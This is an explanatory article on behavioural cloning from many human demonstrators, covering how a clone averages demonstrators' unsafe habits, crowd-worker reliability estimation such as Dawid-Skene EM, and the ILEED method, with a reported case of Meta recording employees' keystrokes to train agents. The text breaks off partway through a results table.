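# Identifying which human demonstrators a cloned policy should not imitate

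## What a cloned policy takes from the people it copies

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task from recordings of people doing it. The people who supply the recordings are called demonstrators. Engineers use these methods when the goal is hard to write as a numerical reward, or when learning by trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. They have used them for robot arms, driving software and programs that operate a computer.

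Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, called a state. For a car nearing a junction, the state might include its speed, its distance to the line, the signs and the positions of other vehicles, and the actions are amounts of braking, throttle and steering. A trajectory is one recorded run of states and actions by one demonstrator, such as a single drive across town.

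Behavioural cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. It trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the action that the demonstrator took in each recorded state. It needs no reward, no simulator and no judgement of whether the action was good. This makes it easy to apply, but it also means that a policy that predicts people well will reproduce their carelessness.

### Why a clone averages its demonstrators

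Suppose that many people contribute trajectories and that the policy receives the state but not the name of the person acting. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the smallest value of

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi(a\mid s),$$

where $D_i$ is the set of state–action pairs from demonstrator $i$ and $N$ is the number of pairs in all. A pair adds little to the total if the policy gave the recorded action a high probability, and a lot if it gave that action a low one.

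The sum splits up by state. Take a state $s$ that occurs $n(s)$ times in the data, with action $a$ following it $n(s,a)$ times. Its contribution is smallest when $\pi(a\mid s) = n(s,a)/n(s)$, that is, when the policy's probabilities equal the frequencies in the pooled data. Now let demonstrator $i$ account for $n_i(s)$ of those occurrences, and write $\pi_i(a\mid s)$ for the share of them in which that person took action $a$. Adding up over people gives

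$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s) = \sum_i \frac{n_i(s)}{n(s)}\,\pi_i(a\mid s).$$

In each state, the clone is an average of its demonstrators, weighted by how much data each of them supplied there, regardless of how good or careful they were. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) describe ordinary cloning as a special case of their more general model, in which every demonstrator is assumed to be fully expert in every state.

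The result is exact only for a policy flexible enough to match the frequencies. A neural network also has to guess in states that nobody visited, which the formula does not cover. When actions are continuous, a policy can also average different behaviours into one that nobody demonstrated. If half the drivers stop and half pass the line at 10 km/h, a policy that outputs a single speed and minimises squared error will settle on 5 km/h. To avoid this, designers often let the policy output a mixture of several bell curves, which can keep both behaviours at roughly their frequencies in the data.

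### A hundred drivers at a stop sign

One example will serve throughout. A hundred drivers supply data for a driving policy, and all of them reach stop signs equally often. Eighty are careful and roll through without stopping 2% of the time. The other twenty have a habit of rolling through, and do it 60% of the time. The clone's rate is

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.016 + 0.120 = 0.136,

or 13.6%. Nobody in the data drives like that. The clone is almost seven times as likely to roll through as a careful driver, and over ten stop signs it has a 77% chance of doing so at least once, against 18% for the careful driver. Of the 13.6 percentage points, 12 come from the twenty habitual drivers. If someone could pick those twenty out and drop their data, the rate would fall to 2%.

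This example assumes equal exposure, which real data will seldom have. If the habitual drivers covered twice as many stop signs each, their weight would rise from a fifth to a third, and the clone would roll through 21.3% of the time. Exposure can also differ from place to place. Recordings from an industrial road late at night might include only habitual drivers, in which case the clone would roll through 60% of the time there, however careful the other eighty are elsewhere.

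Some systems take the policy's most probable action instead of sampling from its probabilities. A clone run this way would stop at every ordinary sign, where stopping has a probability of 86.4%, but would roll through every sign on the industrial road. Testing it only on ordinary roads would not reveal the habit.

The other choice is whether the policy can see its own recent behavior. Among drivers who have just rolled through one sign, 88% are habitual, so a policy that can see it has just done the same will roll through the next sign with a probability of 53%. In effect, it starts each run as an average driver and comes to drive like a particular one, which in about one run in five is a habitual driver. It still rolls through 13.6% of signs overall, but now does so in streaks.

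### Error, lack of skill and habit

A dataset of this sort mixes at least three kinds of fault, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing about another.

Random error is the simplest kind of error in demonstrations. A driver glances at a child in the back seat and misses the stop sign. The same driver would stop next time, and another driver would make a different mistake. Because these mistakes are scattered over many actions, each wrong action gets little probability in the pooled data, and a policy that takes the most probable action will mostly avoid them. In the example, the careful drivers' 2% is this kind of error.

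Errors from lack of skill are more systematic. A learner driver who cannot yet brake well will brake late at most junctions, and more often in rain or on a hill. These errors are more common in difficult states and may be absent in easy ones. People are also skilled at different things. Beliaev and colleagues imagine one demonstrator who is good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming, so a good policy would copy the first when washing dishes and the second when vacuuming. Unskilled behaviour usually damages the task itself, as when a car overshoots the line or a robot drops a plate.

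An unsafe habit differs from a slip because the person performs it well. A driver who habitually rolls through stop signs slows to walking pace, looks both ways and continues smoothly through the junction, several times a day for years, and arrives slightly earlier than a driver who stops. The habit raises the chance of harm, but in nearly all recordings the task succeeds and no harm occurs. Habits also don't cancel out across people the way slips do. Twenty people who roll through stop signs all add probability to the same action, so the clone's 13.6% comes mostly from habit and very little from error.

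The boundaries are not sharp. A driver may have started making rolling stops because hill starts were difficult, and kept making them after learning to do hill starts. A single recorded rolling stop may also look much the same whether the driver missed the sign or ignored it. Telling the two apart requires comparing one driver's behavior at many signs, which is possible only if we know which trajectories came from the same driver.

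### What the records hold

The trajectories might come with three kinds of information. The first is the demonstrator's identity, which can be a name or an arbitrary number, as long as it stays the same across that person's trajectories. The second is the outcome of the task, such as whether the robot placed the part or the car arrived. The third is safety labels, where someone has marked particular actions, trajectories or people as safe or unsafe.

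Outcomes are only partly useful for deciding whom not to imitate. They expose a learner driver who overshoots, but they count a rolling stop as a success and, if the score rewards speed, rank it above a full stop. Safety labels would identify unsafe demonstrators directly, but someone who already knows what to look for has to watch the recordings and produce them. Identity is easy to record, because most recording systems have a login or a device number. The central case is therefore the one in which identity is the only information available about the demonstrators. Beliaev and colleagues illustrate it with a large collection of chess games in which the players' names are known, but not which players are grandmasters and which are novices.

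In the stop-sign example, data that don't identify the drivers give only an overall rolling-stop rate of 13.6%. A hundred identical drivers who each roll through 13.6% of the time would produce that rate, and so would the mix of eighty careful drivers and twenty habitual ones. More data from separate, anonymous stops would not distinguish the two cases. If the data identify the driver at each stop and include 200 stops per driver, a careful driver should show about 4 rolling stops, give or take 2, and a habitual driver about 120, give or take 7, so a simple count separates the two groups.

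But the count isn't enough to tell which group a policy should copy. A reader of the example knows that stopping is the safe action because the traffic code requires it, whereas a statistical model has only the two clusters of people. It could favour the larger cluster, which is right here, but that assumes the majority acts safely, which may be false. Real data are also harder to work with because nobody has singled out the stop sign as the place to look, among thousands of states in which people differ for innocent reasons.

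### Many demonstrators in practice

Robotics datasets commonly have many contributors because one person cannot supply enough data or variety. Beliaev and colleagues cite RoboTurk, which gathered robot demonstrations from 54 people, and Robomimic, which divides its data into six types of demonstrator by level of expertise. Grouping by expertise can miss carelessness, though, because an expert demonstrator can also be careless.

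Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak (2025), in *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles*, trained a planner on the paths of other cars recorded by an autonomous vehicle's sensors. They treated these paths as additional expert demonstrations, though the drivers had never volunteered as demonstrators. They discarded cars that dropped out of view, strayed more than 50 metres away or stood outside the drivable area. From the rest they sampled mainly those that turned most, measured by adding up the changes in heading over time. They did not consider whether the driver obeyed the law. A car that goes straight across a junction gets the same score whether it stopped or rolled, so rolling stops would enter the training data about as often as local drivers make them.

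Sonmez and colleagues report that the extra data reduced collisions and let their planner perform about as well with a tenth of the original dataset as with all of it. That is a fair reason to keep using strangers' driving. Their planner also passes its candidate paths through hand-written checks on comfort, traffic rules and time to collision, but these can catch a bad habit only if the designers foresaw it. A stranger's car that passes once also leaves too short a record to estimate its driver's habits.

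Office work became a source of demonstrations on a large scale in 2026. Reuters reported in *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) that Meta had told staff in April it was installing software on the computers of its US-based employees to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional screenshots. The company wanted the data to train agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, and said its models struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. The memo announcing the tool, called the Model Capability Initiative, said employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". In *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, Roytburg (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had also sought training data from real work by asking contractors to upload presentations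 and spreadsheets from their previous jobs, though finished documents show the result of the work and leave out most of how people did it.

Meta's staff objected at once. They could not opt out at first, and they feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration papers and card details, or help to build their replacements, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Lawyers consulted by Reuters thought that US federal law set no limit on such monitoring and that European law would probably forbid it. In early June Meta partly gave way, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to an internal memo described in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026).

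On 22 June, Meta announced that it was pausing the whole programme. According to a Reuters story on MyJoyOnline, an employee had found that anyone in the company could open the collected data, which included private conversations and performance records. Meta said it had no sign of improper access. By mid-September, more than 1,800 employees had signed a petition to scrap the programme, which was still suspended. Meta indicated that participation would be voluntary if the programme resumed. Business Standard adds that the company had not disclosed whether it had trained a model on any of the data.

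The public dispute over Meta's plan to train AI models on recordings of its employees was about privacy, but the plan could also teach the models those employees' bad habits. In a recording quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the plan by saying that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things". He argued that Meta's staff were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to do the same work. This is a reason to choose demonstrators for their skill, but a very able engineer may also click through security warnings unread, keep passwords in a text file or approve a colleague's change without opening it. A clone would copy those actions as often as they appear in the recordings.

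The concessions to privacy would also have affected what a clone learned. If the people who paused the recorder before handling a sensitive document were also the more careful ones, the remaining data on sensitive documents would come disproportionately from less careful people, and the averaging formula would give those people more weight there. Removing every identifier from the recordings would protect employees better, but it would also remove the only information that links a habit to a person. A consistent pseudonym is a possible compromise, although weeks of keystrokes may well reveal who the person is.

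An organisation in this position has trajectories, a number for each demonstrator and no safety labels. Crowdsourcing firms have long faced a similar problem, because they have thousands of workers answering questions and no answer key. Statisticians have built models that estimate each worker's reliability from the answers alone. The question is whether such models can find the demonstrators whose unsafe habits a policy should not copy, and under what conditions they would pick out the wrong people or nobody.

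## How crowd-worker reliability is estimated without an answer key

When workers hired online disagree about, say, which breed of dog a photograph shows, the crowdsourcing firm has to decide whom to believe. It can mix in control questions whose answers it already knows and drop the workers who get them wrong. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the platforms' main method, but somebody has to supply the answers. Taking the majority's answer to each question needs no key, but it counts a careless worker's vote as much as an expert's.

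The problem arose earlier in medicine, where patient records contain errors even when nobody can check them against the patient's true condition. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from the records alone. Most later models of crowd workers simplify or extend their model.

### A hidden answer for each item

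In the Dawid–Skene model, each item $j$ has one true answer $y_j$ out of $K$ options. This answer is a latent variable, an unrecorded quantity that we have to infer from the data. Each worker $i$ has a confusion matrix $A_i$, whose entry $A_i(k',k)$ is the probability that the worker answers $k'$ when the true answer is $k$.

A worker who watches driving clips for traffic offences might flag 60% of the clips that contain an offence and 5% of those that don't. Her flag is strong evidence of an offence, because she is twelve times as likely to flag a clip that contains one as a clip that doesn't. When she doesn't flag a clip, that is much weaker evidence of lawful driving, because she is only about 2.4 times as likely to leave a lawful clip unflagged as one with an offence. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

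The model also needs a rule for combining workers. It treats their answers as independent once the true answer is fixed, so that knowing one worker got an item wrong makes it no more likely that another did. If $d(k)$ is the share of items whose true answer is $k$, and $x_{ij}$ is worker $i$'s answer to item $j$, the probability of all the answers to that item is

$$\Pr(\text{answers to } j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} d(k)\prod_i A_i(x_{ij},k),$$

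where the product runs over the workers who answered it.

To apply this to demonstrators, we would treat each state as an item, the good action in that state as the hidden true answer, and each demonstrator's action as their answer. Reliability, which for a worker is the probability of giving the true answer, would then be a demonstrator's probability of taking the good action.

### Alternating between answers and workers

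Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM) to estimate the true answers and each worker's error rates together, without knowing either beforehand. The algorithm starts from a guess, then alternates between counting each worker's errors against the current estimated answers and using Bayes' rule to re-estimate the answers from those error rates.

The E-step takes the current confusion matrices as correct and computes the probability $q_j(k)$ that item $j$ has true answer $k$:

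$$q_j(k)=\frac{d(k)\prod_i A_i(x_{ij},k)}{\sum_{l} d(l)\prod_i A_i(x_{ij},l)}.$$

The M-step takes those probabilities as correct and re-estimates the workers and the shares of each answer:

$$A_i(k',k)=\frac{\sum_{j} q_j(k)\,\mathbb{1}[x_{ij}=k']}{\sum_{j} q_j(k)},\qquad d(k)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} q_j(k).$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[x_{ij}=k']$ equals 1 if worker $i$ answered $k'$ and 0 otherwise, the sums for $A_i$ run over the items that worker $i$ answered, and $J$ is the total number of items. The formulas count items fractionally, so an item with a 70% chance of having true answer $k$ counts as 0.7 of an item with that answer. The two steps repeat until the estimates stabilize.

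For a question with $K$ options, a full confusion matrix has $K(K-1)$ free parameters per worker, or twenty when there are five options. The one-coin model has only one, the probability $p_i$ that worker $i$ answers correctly, which is the same whatever the true answer is. It assumes that a worker who is wrong picks one of the wrong answers at random. The M-step sets $p_i$ to the average probability, over the items the worker answered, that the worker's answer was right.

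Suppose that three workers have estimated accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. The first worker answers yes and the other two answer no. The E-step compares 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 for yes with 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 for no, so the probability of yes is 49%. The first worker therefore gets credit for 0.49 of a correct answer, and each of the others for 0.51. If later rounds raise only the first worker's estimated accuracy, to 0.95, the values become 0.057 and 0.028, and the probability of yes rises to 67%, so the first worker's answer now outweighs the other two.

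In effect, the E-step is a weighted vote. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) proves that, for two equally likely answers and known accuracies $p_i$, the best rule gives each worker a weight of $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. A worker who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so that worker's yes counts as evidence for no.

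EM never makes the fit worse from one round to the next, but it can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. Shah and Zhou (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, prove that switching to a convex fitting criterion, which is bowl-shaped so that any low point is the lowest, cannot remove this risk. No convex criterion can both distinguish able workers from less able ones and allow for workers who guess. The starting values therefore matter, and they are usually based on the majority's answers.

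Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, compared EM started in this way with a plain majority vote on five sets of real crowd answers:

| Task | Options | Workers | Items | Error of majority vote | Error of Dawid–Skene EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 2 | 39 | 108 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 2 | 164 | 800 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Document quality | 2 | 762 | 19,033 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
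| Dog breeds | 4 | 52 | 807 | 19.6% | 16.7% |
| Relevance of search results | 5 | 177 | 2,665 | 26.9% | 15.7% |

More careful starting values, designed to guarantee a good result, changed the error by at most about one percentage point. The gains over majority vote are real, though modest on three of the five tasks. They measure how accurately the answers were recovered. Choosing demonstrators depends more on the reliability estimates, which these results test only indirectly, because many different sets of weights would produce the same winning answers.

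### Why agreement reveals reliability

It may seem odd that answers alone could show who is reliable. For two options and the one-coin model, a short derivation explains it. Code the answers as +1 and −1, and let $G$ be the true answer to an item. Worker $i$'s answer is $X_i = G Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is +1 if the worker is right and −1 if the worker is wrong. The average of $Z_i$ is

$$w_i = p_i - (1-p_i) = 2p_i - 1,$$

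which is 1 for a perfect worker, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Now multiply two workers' answers to the same item:

$$X_1X_2 = G^2 Z_1Z_2 = Z_1Z_2.$$

The true answer drops out, because $G^2$ is 1 in either case. If the two workers' errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

$$c_{12} = \mathbb{E}[X_1X_2] = w_1w_2.$$

Anyone can measure $c_{12}$ without an answer key. It is the share of items on which the two workers agree, minus the share on which they disagree. A third worker gives two more such equations, $c_{13}=w_1w_3$ and $c_{23}=w_2w_3$, and the three together yield

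$$w_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 again, $w$ is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first two workers agree on 74% of items and disagree on 26%, so $c_{12}=0.48$. Similarly, $c_{13}=0.32$ and $c_{23}=0.24$. These three numbers alone give $w_1^2 = 0.48\times 0.32/0.24 = 0.64$, so $w_1=\pm 0.8$. The positive root gives the correct accuracy of 0.9, and dividing $c_{12}$ and $c_{13}$ by it gives $w_2=0.6$ and $w_3=0.4$. Bonald and Combes built an estimation method on this identity. For each worker, it uses the two other workers who agree or disagree with each other most strongly.

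Estimating each worker's accuracy from agreement alone takes at least three informative workers. Two workers provide only the product $w_1w_2$, and a value of 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 as well as 0.98 and 0.75. Adding a third worker who guesses doesn't help, because every product involving that worker is zero. With fewer than three informative workers, the estimate needs information from another source. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran Dawid–Skene EM on just two workers, both language models classifying code comments. It used 400 human labels to set the starting values and added a prior assumption that each model was more often right than wrong.

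The identity is exact for averages over infinitely many items, but the ratio can be far off when there are few. With 100 shared items, $c_{23}$ has a standard error of about 0.1. If it came out at 0.34 instead of 0.24, the first worker's estimated accuracy would fall from 90% to 84%. If it came out at 0.14, $w_1^2$ would be 1.1, which is impossible. With 10,000 shared items, an error of one standard error would move the estimate by only about one percentage point. Many more items are needed when the comparison workers are poor. Bonald and Combes's bounds imply that if the $w$ of the best available pair of comparison workers halves, the number of items needed for the same precision rises about sixteenfold.

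### The mirror-image solution

The negative root, $w_1=-0.8$, is also valid. Because all three products are positive, the workers' values of $w$ must share a sign, so there are two solutions. In one, the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In the other, they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and every true answer is reversed. Both solutions predict exactly the same pattern of answers. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright, 2016) makes the general point that reversing all the true answers and swapping each worker's chances of being right and wrong leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The model is therefore not identifiable, meaning that no number of answers from the same workers could single out one setting of its parameters.

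Researchers have to settle the sign by making an assumption. Shah and Zhou list three in use: every worker is at least as good as chance, the workers' average accuracy is at least one half, or one particular worker beats chance. Zhang and colleagues' program explicitly applies the averaging version. If the estimated accuracies average less than chance, it reflects them all to the other side, so that with two options 0.1 becomes 0.9. Even with an assumption, the sign is easy to determine only when the crowd is clearly better than chance. Bonald and Combes show that the number of items needed to get it right grows without limit as the average $w$ approaches zero.

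For the hundred drivers at the stop sign, the average reliability is 86.4% if stopping is the right answer and 13.6% if rolling through is, so the assumption implies that stopping is right. It would imply the wrong answer if most of the crowd were worse than chance. A similar ambiguity arises in imitation models that mix a good policy with a bad one.

Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright defend the stronger assumption, that nobody is worse than chance on any question, by citing studies in which crowd workers at worst answered at random. The assumption is reasonable for people who have no motive to be wrong, but it does not hold for habits. A driver who rolls through 60% of stop signs out of habit, not by guessing, is worse than chance at stop signs in particular.

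### Difficulty, skills and groups

The basic model gives a worker the same chance of error on every item with the same true answer. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, let items differ in difficulty. In their model, worker $i$ answers item $j$ correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-e_i/\exp(d_j))},$$

where $e_i$ is the worker's expertise and $d_j$ the item's difficulty. A worker with $e_i=2$ is right 88% of the time on an item with $d_j=0$, but only 61% of the time on one with $d_j=1.5$. As difficulty grows, everyone approaches 50%. A negative $e_i$ describes someone who tends to give the wrong answer. The model keeps a good worker who happened to get hard items from looking like a bad one, which is also a concern for demonstrators, some of whom drive in worse traffic than others.

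Ignoring difficulty also distorts the agreement calculation. Suppose half the items are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half are so hard that everyone guesses. Each worker is right 75% of the time. Any two workers always agree on the easy items and agree half the time on the hard ones, so every $c$ equals 0.5. The identity then gives $w^2=0.5$, or an accuracy of about 85%. This estimate is too high for every worker because their errors all fall on the same half of the items.

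A model that gives each worker a single expertise number still ranks workers the same way on every item. If one driver has more expertise than another, the model assumes that driver is more likely to be right both at stop signs and on icy bends. The permutation-based model of Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright drops the exact formula relating expertise to accuracy but keeps the ranking, so neither model fits a skilful driver with one bad habit.

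Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, loosened this restriction. They represented each image as a point in an abstract space whose dimensions stand for its characteristics, and described each worker by competence, expertise and bias. Competence is how noisy the worker's judgements are, expertise is which characteristics the worker responds to, and bias is the threshold the worker applies. Two people judging rolling stops might both measure speed well, yet one might flag any car that is still moving and the other only cars above 5 km/h. Their disagreement is systematic and doesn't come from carelessness, which makes this kind of bias the closest thing to a habit in crowd models. The model can also find groups of workers with different skills and knowledge.

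Other models include the groups from the start. In Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*, every worker belongs to one of a limited number of clusters, and all members of a cluster have the same confusion matrix. The program estimates the clusters and their matrices together with the true answers. The main benefit is that it can pool data from workers who each answered very few questions.

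Imamura and colleagues tested this on simulated crowds of 100 workers and 1,000 two-option items. Honest workers were right about 91% of the time on average and adversarial ones about 9%, and the share of adversaries ranged from none to half. When each worker answered only two or ten items, the ordinary Dawid–Skene model did little better than chance, while the clustered model stayed accurate. With 100 answers per worker, both models were accurate even when adversaries made up nearly half the crowd. The clustered model's advantage on sparse data would matter when each demonstrator has recorded only a few trajectories. But the simulated adversaries were close to mirror images of the honest workers on every item, so the two groups were about as easy to separate as possible. A demonstrator who behaves like everyone else except at stop signs would be much harder to detect.

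### Workers who err together

All these estimates depend on workers having items in common, but not every worker has to answer every item. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that a worker's confusion matrix can still be recoverable from the items that worker shares with enough suitable others. Crowdsourcing firms can arrange this overlap by sending the same photograph to several people. But drivers choose their own routes, and two of them will hardly ever meet the same speed, distance and traffic, so someone has to decide which states count as the same item.

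*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists consistent worker behaviour and independent errors among the assumptions of the Dawid–Skene model. A driver who rolls through stop signs only when late for work violates the first assumption, and the model would treat that driver as moderately unreliable all the time.

The assumption that workers make errors independently is the one most likely to fail when the errors come from habits. In the earlier example, people watch driving clips and flag offences of many kinds. One clip in five contains a rolling stop. Anna and Ben both regard rolling stops as normal driving, so they never flag them. On all other clips, each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, so each is right on 72% of clips overall. Carla is right on 80% of clips of every kind, including those with rolling stops.

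Anna and Ben always agree on the rolling stops, so their agreement score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.712. Each one's score with Carla is 0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.264. Put into the identity, these numbers give:

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 72% | 92% |
| Ben | 72% | 92% |
| Carla | 80% | 66% |

The calculation rates Carla, the best of the three, as the worst by a wide margin. It cannot represent a shared mistake, so it attributes all of Anna and Ben's agreement to their both knowing the truth, and Carla's disagreement with them to her errors. Full confusion matrices would not solve this, because they could record that Anna and Ben each miss many offences but not that they miss the same ones.

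The problem becomes detectable with a fourth worker, Dan, who is as accurate as Carla and makes independent errors. Comparing Anna with Carla and Dan gives her correct accuracy of 72%, and comparing Carla with Anna and Dan gives the correct 80%, but comparing Carla with Anna and Ben still gives 66%. With three workers, the identity fits any plausible set of agreement scores perfectly, but with four, contradictory estimates are a sign that somebody's errors are not independent. The contradiction goes unnoticed unless someone checks for it. Bonald and Combes's method would estimate Carla's and Dan's accuracy using the pair with the strongest agreement, Anna and Ben, and would rank both below that pair despite its blind spot. Unusually strong agreement doesn't show that a pair is wrong, however, since it could equally come from knowledge that the other workers lack.

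Some models account for errors that workers share. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a survey, notes that people with similar training may respond to the same task in similar ways. It describes a two-layer model in which each group of workers has a hidden answer to every item, which may be wrong, and the members give noisy versions of that answer. The model treats the groups' answers, but not the members' answers, as independent given the truth. The method finds the groups from the correlations between workers, estimates each group's answers, and then treats each group as a single worker.

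These groups differ from the clusters of Imamura and colleagues, whose members have the same error rates but may err on different items. A shared habit would make people err on the same items. On simulated data with 80 workers in four groups, methods that first estimated the groups recovered the answers more accurately than the same methods without that step. This is weak evidence about real crowds, because the simulated data had the grouped structure that these methods are designed to find. If everyone in a group makes the same mistakes, adding more of its members adds almost no information about the truth. The 80 workers then amount to four independent sources, one more than the minimum, and those four must still do better than chance on average.

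## Treating a demonstrator's faults as noise around one good policy

A crowdsourcing firm can put its data in a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item. Recordings of people driving don't fit such a table, because drivers seldom meet the same states, and the states a driver meets depend on what that driver just did. Someone who brakes late will often be close to a junction and still going too fast, a state that a careful driver hardly ever reaches. Beliaev and colleagues also point out that a state may have several good actions. Behind a slow tractor, a driver can reasonably wait or overtake. If two drivers choose differently there, both their agreement scores fall, though neither has made a mistake.

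The hidden truth therefore has to be a whole policy, with a probability for each action, instead of one right answer per state. That policy also has to work when a machine runs it. A firm is finished once it has recovered the right answers, but a policy that makes a small error ends up in a slightly unfamiliar state, where it is likely to make a larger one. Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) argue in *VILD* that this problem, called compounding error, makes methods taken straight from crowdsourcing unsuitable for imitation. Demonstrators of mixed quality make it worse, because the good and bad ones tend to visit very different states.

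### One policy, blurred to different degrees

Beliaev and colleagues call their method ILEED, after the title of their paper. It assumes that all demonstrators follow the same good policy $\pi^*$ and fall short of it only by acting at random some of the time. How often demonstrator $i$ follows the good policy in state $s$ is that person's expertise there:

$$\rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

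Here $f(s)$ is the state embedding, a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from the state. Each number represents how much some skill matters in that state. The demonstrator embedding $\omega_i$ is a list of the same length showing how good demonstrator $i$ is at each skill. The dot product multiplies the matching entries and adds them up, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. If an icy bend has the embedding (1, 0) and a stop sign has (0, 1), a driver with $\omega_i=(3,-2)$ has an expertise of 0.95 on the bend and 0.12 at the sign. Nobody specifies the skills in advance, so the program has to find embeddings that explain the data.

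The demonstrator's behaviour is then a blend of the good policy and a uniform choice among the available actions:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. When there are two actions and one of them is certainly right, the chance of taking it is $p=(1+\rho)/2$. So $\rho=2p-1$, which is the quantity $w$ from the agreement calculation for crowd workers. The difference is that $w$ could be negative and expertise can't. ILEED therefore has the assumption that nobody is worse than chance built into its formula. This rules out the mirror-image solution, and it also rules out a driver who does the wrong thing more often than not.

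Training minimises

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log \pi_i(a\mid s).$$

This is the loss for behavioural cloning, except that it scores each action against the blurred policy of the person who took it. The program adjusts the policy and both sets of embeddings together, in small steps that reduce the loss, rather than alternating between two steps as EM does. When someone's actions fit badly, it can lower its estimate of that person's expertise instead of changing the policy to fit them.

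An example from the paper shows why this can beat averaging. In one state with three actions, the good policy takes them with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. One demonstrator follows it exactly. The other has an expertise of 1/7 there, which gives 40%, 30% and 30%. A clone learns the average, 60%, 20% and 20%, which matches neither demonstrator. ILEED can predict both exactly, but only by taking 80/10/10 as the good policy and giving the second demonstrator low expertise, because blurring can turn 80/10/10 into 40/30/30 but not 40/30/30 into 80/10/10.

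For continuous actions such as steering angles, ILEED models the good policy as a bell curve or a mixture of several, and divides the variance of each curve by the demonstrator's expertise. An expertise of 0.25 doubles the standard deviation but doesn't change the mean.

### When the data single out the good policy

Blurring also creates an ambiguity, because different combinations of policy and expertise can predict the same data. If the best drivers stop at 98% of stop signs, they may have an expertise of 0.96 and be following a policy that always stops, or have full expertise and be following a policy that stops 98% of the time. More generally, the program can make the policy blurrier and raise everyone's expertise to compensate, or do the opposite.

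Beliaev and colleagues prove that the good policy is nevertheless unique under certain conditions. The main one is that the states share skills, so that the embedding of each state is a weighted sum of the embeddings of others. Suppose the embedding for a rainy night is the sum of those for a dry night and a rainy day. Adding embeddings multiplies the odds of expertise, $\rho/(1-\rho)$, and this ties the three states together. The table follows two drivers, Erik and Farah, through a wrong solution that inflates their expertise by a fifth on dry nights and rainy days:

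| | Dry night | Rainy day | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erik, true expertise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Erik, inflated | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Farah, true expertise | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Farah, inflated | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

On dry nights and rainy days, a blurrier policy exactly offsets the inflated expertise estimates. On rainy nights, Erik's estimated expertise rises by 38% and Farah's by 10%, and no single policy can offset both, so the wrong solution would not fit the data. If every state required its own skill, the program could inflate each skill separately and the wrong solution would still fit.

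The proof assumes the state embeddings are known. In practice the program has to learn them from the same recordings, and then the guarantee no longer applies. The analysis also assumes that every demonstrator has some chance of visiting every state, and that demonstrators' faults are random noise.

Even when the best solution is unique, the program may stop at a poor one, as EM can. Beliaev and colleagues measured this with ten simulated demonstrators in a small grid world with obstacles. With one starting point, the learned policy beat the average demonstrator in 37% of trials. When they tried twenty and kept the best-fitting result, it did so in 84%.

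### Tests on simulated and human demonstrators

The main simulated tests used the same sort of grid world, in which an agent scores up to 1 for reaching a goal and suffers a large penalty if it hits an obstacle. The ten demonstrators were copies of a trained policy that acted at random some of the time, exactly as the model assumes. Only the mix of expertise varied:

| Expertise of the ten demonstrators | Cloning | ILEED |
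|---|---|---|
| One at 0.99, nine at 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
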